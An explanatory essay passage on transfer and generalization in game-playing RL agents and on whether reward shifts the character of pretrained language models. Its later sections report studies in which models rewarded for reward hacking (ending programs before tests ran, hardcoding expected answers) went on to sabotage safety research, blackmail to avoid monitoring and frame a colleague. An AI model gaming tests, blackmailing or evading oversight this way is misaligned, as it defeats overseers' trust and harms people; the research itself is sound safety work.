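Parisotto and colleagues also tested whether a student learns a new game faster than a network with random weights. They trained a larger student on 13 games for 4 million frames each, removed its output layer, and used the remaining weights to initialize an ordinary DQN on one of seven other games. (Longer training on the first 13 games made transfer worse, which they attributed to overfitting.) They tried one version of the student that had learned only the experts' action probabilities and another that had also learned to reproduce the experts' internal features.

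These are average scores in five of the seven games after 5 million frames of practice:

| Game | Random weights | Pretrained on actions | Pretrained on actions and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 203 | 309 | 173 |
| Star Gunner | 1,508 | 4,000 | 36,070 |
| Video Pinball | 10,383 | 57,114 | 15,409 |
| Robotank | 21.1 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Gopher | 1,820 | 1,029 | 1,028 |

Pretraining sped up learning in *Breakout*, *Star Gunner* and *Video Pinball*, though the better kind of pretraining differed between games. Features for detecting the ball may have carried over from *Pong*, one of the 13 earlier games, because *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Video Pinball* all involve keeping a ball in play with a paddle.

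In *Robotank*, pretraining slowed learning. After 10 million frames, the network that started with random weights scored 34.0 and the pretrained ones about 23. Parisotto and colleagues call this negative transfer and suggest the game was too different from the others, since it was the only one with a first-person 3D view. Scores in *Gopher* fluctuate a lot, so a difference at any one point means little, even though pretraining looks just as harmful there. For example, the score of the network that started with random weights fell from 1,820 to 633 between 5 and 7 million frames.

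The same pretrained weights helped or hurt depending on the game that came next. An average over all seven games would have hidden this.

### One network for 57 games

IMPALA (Importance Weighted Actor-Learner Architecture, 2018), the system that gave the IMPALA-CNN network its name, learns many games directly from reward. Many processes, called actors, play their own copies of a game and send short records of play to a central learner, which updates the network and sends the new weights back. An actor's weights may be slightly out of date, so the learner scales each step by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the actor's policy, and caps most of these ratios at 1. IMPALA trains on many games by giving different games to different actors.

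Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) report in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that a single IMPALA network reached a median human-normalized score of 59.7% on 57 Atari games, where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. They say this was the best result for one network at the time, but far from the human-level performance of agents that each trained on a single game.

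IMPALA also learned DmLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a 3D world. The tasks require different skills, such as navigation, memory and laser tag, but they share a first-person camera and the same physics, so a network can reuse more of what it learns than it can on Atari. IMPALA averaged 49.4% of human performance on DmLab-30. Part of the shortfall came from IMPALA's action set, which made some tasks impossible, rather than from sharing a network. When Hessel's group added finer turns and the ability to look up and down, IMPALA's average on the training tasks rose to 60.6%.

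### PopArt gives each game its own scale

Hessel and colleagues suspected that reward scale was a large part of the problem. They couldn't fix the scales in advance, because returns grow as an agent improves. Their agent combines IMPALA with PopArt, an earlier method for a single task, and keeps running statistics for each game. After a return $G$ in game $i$, it updates

$$\mu_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu_i + \beta G, \qquad \nu_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu_i + \beta G^2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\nu_i - \mu_i^2}$$

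with $\beta = 0.0003$. Here $\mu_i$ tracks the mean return, $\nu_i$ the mean squared return, and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation. The value function has a separate output $n_i(s)$ for each game, on a normalized scale, and the predicted return is

$$v_i(s) = \sigma_i\, n_i(s) + \mu_i, \qquad n_i(s) = w_i \cdot f(s) + b_i$$

where $f(s)$ stands for the features that all games share, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights of game $i$'s own output. In both updates, PopArt replaces $G - v(s)$ with

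$$\frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(s)$$

Suppose game A has a mean return of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and game B has a mean of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 500. A return of 1.5 in A and one of 1,500 in B both become 1 after normalization, so neither game dominates the update. Actual Atari games also differ widely in scale. Without reward clipping, the running mean went above 2,500 in *Crazy Climber* and never above 15 in *Bowling*.

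Normalization alone would create a new difficulty, since every change in $\mu_i$ or $\sigma_i$ would alter the value function's predictions although the network had learned nothing new. PopArt prevents this by correcting the output weights. If the statistics change to $\mu_i'$ and $\sigma_i'$, the new weights must satisfy

$$\sigma_i'\,(w_i' \cdot f(s) + b_i') + \mu_i' = \sigma_i\,(w_i \cdot f(s) + b_i) + \mu_i$$

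for every possible $f(s)$. The parts that multiply $f(s)$ have to match, and so do the constants, which gives

$$w_i' = k\,w_i, \qquad b_i' = k\,b_i + \frac{\mu_i - \mu_i'}{\sigma_i'}, \qquad \text{where } k = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i'}$$

For example, let $\mu = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 500$, and let the network output 0.4, which means a predicted return of 1,200. Suppose $\mu$ then changes to 1,100 and $\sigma$ to 400 (a much bigger change than one real update would make). Without the correction, the same output would mean a predicted return of 400 × 0.4 + 1,100 = 1,260. With the correction, $k$ is 500/400 = 1.25 and the output becomes 1.25 × 0.4 − 100/400 = 0.25, so the predicted return is still 400 × 0.25 + 1,100 = 1,200.

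Only the value function requires the game's identity, and the agent uses that function only in training. All games share one policy, which must identify the game from the screen.

The next table compares the two agents. Atari episodes began either after some idle steps ("idle starts") or partway through a human's game ("human starts"). Atari scores are medians over 57 games. DmLab-30 scores are averages over the training tasks, with each task's score capped at 100%.

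| Agent | Clipped rewards: idle starts | Clipped rewards: human starts | Unclipped rewards: idle starts | Unclipped rewards: human starts | DmLab-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 28.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 60.6% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 101.5% | 107.0% | 93.7% | 73.5% |

Without clipping, ordinary IMPALA learned essentially nothing in at least half of the games. PopArt raised the median to 107.0%, almost as high as with clipping.

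### Less interference, but no proof of help

PopArt also gives the value function 57 outputs instead of one, and the extra weights might have explained the improvement. To test this, Hessel's group trained an IMPALA agent with separate outputs but no normalization. It did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA, so the improvement came from the rescaling. With the same image layers and the same games, the score rose from 59.7% to 110.7% once each game's updates had a similar size. Limited capacity therefore can't have held the original agent at 59.7%, and much of the harm must have come from reward scale.

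How much of that harm came from other games is less certain. Badly scaled updates can also slow an agent that plays only one game, and Hessel and colleagues note that normalization can make tuning easier in that case too. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to compare single-game agents with and without PopArt.

The same gap in the evidence leaves it unclear whether the games helped each other. The median of 110.7% is measured relative to a human player, whereas $T_i$ is measured relative to a network trained on one game. A joint network could beat the human in most games and still score lower in every game than comparable networks each trained on one game. PopArt removes an obstacle to learning many games together, but this shows only that the games interfere less with each other.

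Hessel's group made one comparison with single-game agents. Their network processed 11.4 billion frames, as many as 57 separate DQN agents trained for 200 million frames each, and performed better than those agents. But DQN was an older algorithm with a smaller network, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of sharing one network across games. The 11.4 billion frames also cover only one agent. Hessel's group tuned the training settings by running 24 agents in parallel, which together would have played about 24 times as many frames.

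### ScaleZero and its 26 specialists

Some later work has moved from plain policies to world models, networks that learn to predict what will happen next in a game. An agent can plan with such a model, or practise inside it, without playing the real game. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) started from UniZero, an agent that searches through possible futures in its world model before each move. They trained one UniZero network on eight Atari games. It learned *Pong* steadily, but its performance in *Seaquest* and *Chopper Command* improved at first and then collapsed.

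During the collapse, a growing share of the network's units became almost inactive, and the numbers it used to represent the game state became very large. Pu's group interpret this as a loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data. They think games that are easy to learn dominate the shared updates and leave the network unable to adapt to harder ones. If they are right, interference can lastingly reduce the network's ability to learn.

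Pu and colleagues tried five kinds of change. Telling the network which game it was playing sped up learning on the easy games but helped little on the hard ones. A method that adjusts the weight of each game's gradient made every training step about 40% slower and helped only in some games. The most effective change was a mixture of experts, which replaces some layers with several small sub-networks and a router that decides which to use. They used eight sub-networks, of which the router picks one at a time, plus another that is always active. If the router picked at random, two games would use the same one of the eight only an eighth of the time. Their gradients can conflict within these eight only when both games use the same one. Every game still uses the rest of the network.

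The resulting agent, ScaleZero, learned 26 games with one network. The baseline was 26 UniZero agents, each trained on one game. Scores are human-normalized, so a score of 1 matches human play.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 26 separate UniZero agents | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| One UniZero network for all games | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| One ScaleZero network for all games | 0.39 | 0.16 |

ScaleZero's mean score is 0.01 higher than the specialists', which Pu's group take as a sign of positive transfer. With 26 games, though, an improvement of 0.26 in a single game would raise the mean by that much. ScaleZero's median score is about a quarter lower than the specialists'.

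On 18 simulated control tasks, ScaleZero had a higher median score than the specialists (887 against 875) but a lower mean (770 against 787), the reverse of the Atari result. The specialists scored higher on 11 of the 18 tasks. In discussing these results, Pu and colleagues call the median particularly informative for an agent that should do well across many tasks. The specialists had the higher median on Atari.

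The comparison is also unequal because ScaleZero differs from UniZero in its image network, its way of normalizing the game state and its mixture of experts, any of which might also help an agent that learns a single game. A fair test of transfer would need 26 separate ScaleZero agents, each trained on one game. The UniZero results come closer to a fair test because they cover both single-game and joint training, and joint training lowered the mean from 0.38 to 0.31 and the median from 0.21 to 0.16. The evidence therefore suggests that joint training still did harm, and that a better design made up for some of it.

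### Joint world models

Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, compared joint and specialist world models of the same design and size for the same 26 games. Kim tested how well the models predicted recorded play.

The recordings came from PPO agents that had already trained on each game. An agent that always plays well would never show the model what happens after a mistake, while random play would never reach the later stages of a game. Kim therefore recorded 100,000 steps per game, about two hours of play, and made the agent act at random with a probability that fell as the recording went on:

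$$p = 1 - \frac{\log_{10}(1+i)}{5}$$

This is 0.4 at step $i = 999$, 0.2 at step 9,999, and 0 by the last step. Every world model used the same image compressor, trained on all the games, so the comparison concerns only how the models predict what happens next.

When both models had 24 layers of the same width, the specialist model had a lower error on held-out recordings than the joint model in all four games Kim shows. Kim calls this negative transfer and attributes it to capacity, since the joint model has to divide the same number of weights among 26 games.

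The joint model improved with size, which fits this explanation. But Kim concludes that scaling has not yet overcome the disadvantage, even though the largest joint model has about 1.2 billion weights. That is roughly 16 times as many as a 24-layer specialist has, but fewer than 26 such specialists have in total. Limited capacity may be the whole explanation, or the games may also interfere in other ways.

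Joint training also avoided the overfitting seen in some specialist models. For six games, including *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, larger specialist models fitted their training data almost perfectly but made worse predictions on held-out recordings. In *Pong* and *Qbert*, the error rose with size and then fell again. Once the joint model was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger either reduced the error or left it unchanged in every game.

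A small follow-up experiment suggests that the variety of the training data contributes to this independently of the amount. With 100,000 frames of the maze game *Amidar*, the error began to rise when the model grew from 12 to 24 layers. When Kim replaced half of those frames with frames from *Assault*, a shooting game, the error on *Amidar* kept falling up to 48 layers. Replacing them with frames from *Gopher* had a much weaker effect. Kim tried only these two pairs and calls the results preliminary.

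Other games can therefore reduce overfitting and still lower performance, as random cropping did in some Procgen games.

Kim trained PPO policies only inside the specialist models, so whether a joint model's higher prediction error would lead to worse play is untested. The policies recovered a median of 77% of the original agents' advantage over random play. In three of four games, the model size with the lower prediction error also produced the better player, and in the fourth there was little difference, so prediction error is a reasonable guide to how useful a specialist model is.

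| | ScaleZero | Kim's joint model |
|---|---|---|
| What was measured | Scores in the games | Error in predicting recorded play |
| Compared with | 26 agents of an older design | Specialist models of the same design and size |
| Result | Higher mean, lower median | Higher error in all four games shown |

The two results are compatible. A better design can help a jointly trained agent match older single-game agents on average, but a single-game agent of the same design would still do better.

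### Joint scores and new levels

None of these Atari comparisons tests an agent on new levels, so neither a high score after joint training nor a lower score than single-game agents shows how well a network generalizes.

Hessel's Atari experiments offer a hint about how agents handle unfamiliar situations. Human starts place the agent at points in the game that it may not have reached in the same way itself. Starting there lowered IMPALA's median score from 59.7% to 28.5%, but PopArt's only from 110.7% to 101.5%. This is a weak test because the games were the same as in training.

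The other hint comes from DmLab-30, where two of the 30 tasks have separate versions for testing. Testing on these versions lowered the average score from 60.6% to 58.4% for IMPALA and from 73.5% to 72.8% with PopArt. If the other 28 scores were the same in both averages, the drop on the two tasks was about 33 points each for IMPALA and about 10 with PopArt. Two tasks are too few for a general conclusion, but they show how an average over many tasks can almost hide a large generalization gap.

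A joint network could show negative transfer on its training levels and still have a smaller generalization gap than a single-game network. For example, if a single-game network scores 0.60 on its training levels and 0.40 on new ones, and a joint network scores 0.50 and 0.45, transfer is negative on the training levels (−0.10) and positive on the new ones (+0.05), and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to train both kinds of network on games with level generators, such as those in Procgen, and report each network's scores on training and new levels.

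## From narrow game agents to pretrained models: the argument and its objections

A pretrained model has learned from a large, varied body of data before any reinforcement learning. The best-known examples are large language models, which first learn to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Their developers then train them further, partly with rewards. The failures of game agents can serve as one half of an argument about why reward affects such models differently:

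1. What an agent trained from scratch learns stays tied to its training levels.
2. It stays tied to them because play is the agent's only source of concepts.
3. A pretrained model already has general concepts, including concepts of kinds of character, such as an honest helper or a cheat.
4. Reward on a narrow task can therefore shift broad traits in a pretrained model, while in a game agent it produces only a local policy, one that works in situations like those it trained on.

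Premise 1 is too strong. After training on a few thousand levels, CoinRun agents can play new levels about as well as old ones. But when the coin is moved from its usual place, they run past it, so what they learn is tied to the range of situations in training. With that correction, the premise is plausible, though it leaves open how wide the range can be.

### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on prior knowledge by altering a game so that this knowledge didn't help. Forty people played the original, a small platform game, without instructions and finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. Another forty played a version with meaningless textures in place of the pictures, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A reinforcement learning agent with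 an added bonus for exploring needed about 4 million actions for either version.

Dubey's group then built a larger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, and recruited 120 new players for each version. The route to the door was always the same. The table gives averages per player.

| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
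| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

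The most useful knowledge was very general. Players did worse when they couldn't tell objects from their surroundings, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike, than when they didn't know what a key or a ladder is for. They did worst when all the cues were hidden. Many then gave up, and many said they could finish the game only by memorizing it, which is also what agents do when they train on too few levels.

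The agent's results on smaller versions of the game complicate premise 2. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the empty space did not significantly affect the agent, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey's group attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere on the screen. So even with random weights, the network has one useful assumption built in by its designers, and play is not quite its only source of concepts.

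The study shows that prior concepts make learning faster. It doesn't show that agents without them can't generalize beyond their training levels, because no human or agent in the study learned on one set of levels and then played another.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, players could see a robot and a princess, but some rewards were hidden in the empty space. All thirty players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that acted at random earned almost four times as much reward.

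### Breadth from play alone

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent, AdA, that became good at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks without language pretraining. AdA learned in XLand, a 3D world whose generator can produce more than $10^{40}$ tasks. Each task has a landscape, a goal, and rules about what happens when certain objects meet. For example, other objects might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube when the two come close. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

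During training, AdA got one to six tries of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world was reset after every try, but AdA kept its memory, so it could earn more reward by using an early try to find out how the objects behaved. During testing, the network's weights were fixed, so any improvement from one try to the next came from memory.

AdA learned from reward in XLand, without human text or recorded human play. It received each goal in a small artificial language. A smaller network guided its first 4 billion training steps, but the Adaptive Agents Team had also trained that network from scratch by reinforcement learning.

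AdA improved with more tries on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks from the generator. The team also designed 30 tasks by hand, and on these AdA improved from try to try about as fast as human players did, though the humans reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Humans solved one task by moving one object with another, but AdA failed it. Such tool use is extremely rare in XLand, so this failure fits the corrected premise 1.

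The number of training tasks mattered even at this scale. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher on unseen tasks than agents trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger of two networks. The team suggests that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. In CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN's gap between training and test performance nearly closed with 4,000 levels, so how many tasks count as a small pool depends heavily on what varies between them.

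AdA needed more than a huge pool of tasks. It did much worse when it trained on tasks picked at random than when a program favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. It also needed a network with attention, which can look up specific moments in its memory. An ordinary recurrent network could not adapt to new tasks.

AdA is strong evidence against the causal claim in premise 2. It learned from play, yet it acquired a strategy as general as trying out combinations of objects and keeping what works. The narrowness of most game agents therefore has more to do with how little their training tasks vary than with learning from play. But all of AdA's test tasks were set in XLand, with the same controls, physics and goal language, so they don't show whether AdA could learn *Pong* any faster than another agent.

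### Pretraining that training undoes

If game agents are held back by a lack of prior concepts, a pretrained agent should beat one trained from scratch on the same game. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that this depends on whether the agent keeps what it learned in pretraining, though their agents were pretrained on gameplay rather than text.

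One test used a robot arm that had to complete four jobs in a row. The agent already knew how to do the last two, but it lost those skills while learning the first two and ended up no better than an agent trained from scratch. To prevent this, Wołczyk's group added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy, measured by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in DrAC. They computed it on situations stored from pretraining, so the agent was free to change its behaviour in the early jobs. With this penalty, it completed all four jobs 80% of the time. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent pretrained on the later rooms and given the same penalty beat both ordinary fine-tuning and training from scratch.

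In *NetHack*, which generates a new dungeon for every run, the agent first learned by imitation from 115 billion steps of a hand-written program's play, and scored about 5,000 points. Further training on reward alone lowered its score, but adding a similar penalty, applied in the situations it met during that training, raised the score to over 10,000.

These results cast doubt on premise 4, which assumes that reward redirects a model's general concepts but otherwise leaves them intact. Reward on one part of a task can also erase what the agent had learned about the rest.

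### Pretrained systems on unfamiliar games

ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent built on a model already trained on images and text. ByteDance trained the agent on over 500 billion tokens (small pieces of data, such as parts of words), including more than 20,000 hours of recorded gameplay. It uses keyboard and mouse actions, so the same network can operate almost any computer game.

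ByteDance reports that its agent came close to the generality of human beginners in 3D browser games it had not seen before. The agent also beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in tests on first-person shooting games. Those three models had extensive pretraining, so general concepts from pretraining were evidently not enough for good play. Practice at acting in games probably explains much of the agent's advantage.

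Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, have risen very quickly. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score at the release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way. The model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

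GPT-6 Astra can therefore play games with unfamiliar rules, which a CoinRun agent cannot do. But pretraining alone can't explain the rise in scores, because Claude Opus 4.6 was also pretrained and scored almost nothing six months earlier. The scores don't show how much of the rise came from more reinforcement learning, larger models or other changes, and the two results for GPT-6 Astra show how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

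### When cheating spreads

Premise 4 is about how reward affects a model's behaviour outside the rewarded task. The main evidence is a November 2025 study of reward hacking by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, after Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks in this study, it also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. These behaviours disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked the model to cheat during training, a remedy called inoculation prompting.

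In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings in Llama-3.3-70B, which anyone can download. They trained it for only 24 updates on 103 programming problems, with the tests changed so that correct solutions would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected answers directly into the code, and its instructions hinted at both tricks.

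The researchers then put the model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for breaking the law. An automated auditor also held conversations with the model designed to bring out harmful or deceptive behaviour. Misbehaviour increased only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the model cheated and misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to.

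Other attempts gave weaker results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models learned to cheat consistently, but the cheating spread to other misbehaviour only in some models and some runs. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help, although Golechha and colleagues agreed in a discussion of the work that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars made this hard to judge. As its title indicates, the second paper's own models cheated without becoming badly misaligned.

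One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's model had also trained on artificial documents. But Jose and Stastny got the effect without such documents, so the documents can't be essential. Premise 4 claims only that reward *can* shift broad traits, and two groups have now seen this happen clearly. Rewarding a pretrained model for cheating does not automatically shift its broad traits.

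### What a reward implies about character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation that relies on premise 3. To predict text written by and about many kinds of people, a language model has to learn to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. On this account, each rewarded response is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

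In its strictest form, the idea is Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the request and $y$ the rewarded response, then

$$\frac{P(\text{cheat}|x,y)}{P(\text{honest}|x,y)} = \frac{P(y|x,\text{cheat})}{P(y|x,\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{cheat})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is a cheat. A cheat would exploit a faulty test 90% of the time, and an honest programmer would do so 1% of the time. After one rewarded exploit, the odds that the Assistant is a cheat rise from 1:99 to 90:99, a probability of about 48%. If the request had asked for the exploit, both characters would have complied 90% of the time, and the probability would have stayed at 1%. This is how the theory explains inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues think the strict form of the theory goes somewhat further than the evidence supports.

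Marks and colleagues cite a study in which narrow training on bad behaviour made GPT-4o misbehave broadly. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The narrow training had apparently used a concept the model already had, which is consistent with premise 3.

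Marks and colleagues also draw the contrast with agents trained from scratch. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from random weights, without training on any human games. Any goals such a network has can't come from human characters, because its training included none.

Researchers can test premises 3 and 4 directly by changing what a model learns before it is trained on a reward, while keeping the reward the same. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 19,000 artificial documents that described reward hackers as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. Then they trained it to cheat on the programming problems. The resulting model appealed to consequences much more often when it answered moral questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found that two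 models can adopt different values after identical training if they learned from different documents beforehand.

The same method failed when Jose and Stastny used it to prevent misbehaviour. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. A model trained on them spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

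Jose and Stastny suspect that the model had already learned to associate cheating with bad character from ordinary text, and that their documents strengthened this association instead of replacing it. They used only one model and one set of tasks, but the result suggests that a model's statements about a concept are a poor predictor of how that concept will affect later training.

### When trained character fails to carry over

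Good traits often don't show up everywhere, though they also should if reward and other training acted on a model's character as a whole. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined the effect of training models on documents about how AI systems behave. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the models improved on tests that resembled the documents, but the benefit disappeared in more realistic tests and after further training in reasoning.

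Personas can also fade when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. For instance, small open models trained to be sarcastic or poetic show these traits clearly in chat. The traits are much harder to recognize in emails the models write as agents, although some trace remains.

Other results show that traits can spread beyond the areas covered in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good behaviour in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in untrained areas.

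Marks and colleagues give a stranger example. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between asking a harmless probability question and asking for help poisoning a city's water, and they ended the text just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the side that led to the harmless question 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Before its assistant training, the same model showed no consistent preference across many versions of the test. The preference affected text that was supposed to come from the user, although the training focused on the Assistant's replies.

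Whether premise 4 holds therefore depends on where the trait is tested, just as a generalization gap depends on where the new levels come from. The premise may also become less true over time. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer reinforcement learning could give models goals that don't belong to any persona, though they saw no sign of this during 2025. A pretrained model would then be more like an agent trained from scratch.

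### Lost skill and changed character

One objection is that the game-agent and language-model studies measure different things. A generalization gap is a loss of skill, whereas the language-model studies measure a change in disposition, meaning what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Skill and disposition can vary independently. For example, a model that has learned to cheat on tests in one programming language might be bad at cheating in another and still be more willing to frame a colleague. Poor generalization of skill in game agents is therefore not evidence that disposition would also generalize poorly.

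In reply, a defender can point to game agents that have something like a disposition. The CoinRun agents that ignored the moved coin kept their skill but pursued the wrong thing. The preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents even extended to objects they had never trained on, but those preferences followed shape and colour, which the agents had learned to distinguish in play. That fits the argument, because reward can't act on a concept of cheating that a network doesn't have.

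One practical problem remains after this reply, which is that a Procgen agent can only press buttons in a game and so cannot blackmail anyone or lie. Its policy may look local partly because researchers can observe it only in the game. AdA would be a fairer comparison. Researchers could reward it for exploiting a flaw in one XLand task and then test whether it looks for flaws in others. If it did, reward could shift a fairly broad trait in an agent with no pretraining on text, and premise 4's contrast between such agents and pretrained models would no longer hold.

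### Pretraining is one difference among many

The two kinds of system also differ in much besides pretraining. Llama-3.3-70B is a transformer with about 70 billion weights, over 100,000 times as many as IMPALA-CNN, and it was trained on text about almost every subject instead of on a single game. Any of these differences could explain why reward has broader effects in the language model. AdA strengthens this objection because a large network with attention, trained on varied tasks, became much more adaptable without any text. But variety alone doesn't guarantee a benefit, since joint training on many Atari games has often lowered scores.

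Defenders of the argument have a good reply for language models. Inoculation prompting changes a few sentences in the instructions, and the experiment with documents about consequences changes what the model reads before the reward. The network's size and design and the programming problems stay the same, but learning to cheat has different effects. Earlier learning and context must therefore influence those effects themselves.

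These experiments all start from a pretrained model, so they can't show what the same reward would do to an equally large network trained from scratch. Wołczyk's group compared pretrained agents with agents trained from scratch, but they pretrained their agents on play and measured skill. In a more decisive experiment, researchers could take two copies of one transformer, pretrain only one on text, and reward both on the same game levels. They could then measure both models' returns on new levels and preferences in new situations.

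Even that comparison would be hard to make fair, because the pretrained copy would have had far more experience. Giving the other copy an equal amount of varied play would remove the imbalance, but that play would itself be a form of pretraining. The Adaptive Agents Team describes AdA, whose network started from random weights, as a step towards a foundation model for reinforcement learning, "pre-trained on a vast task distribution". If that description is right, the argument mainly contrasts narrow and varied earlier experience, and text is one very rich source of variety. Text may still differ in a way that matters for premise 3, because it is full of human characters and XLand has none.
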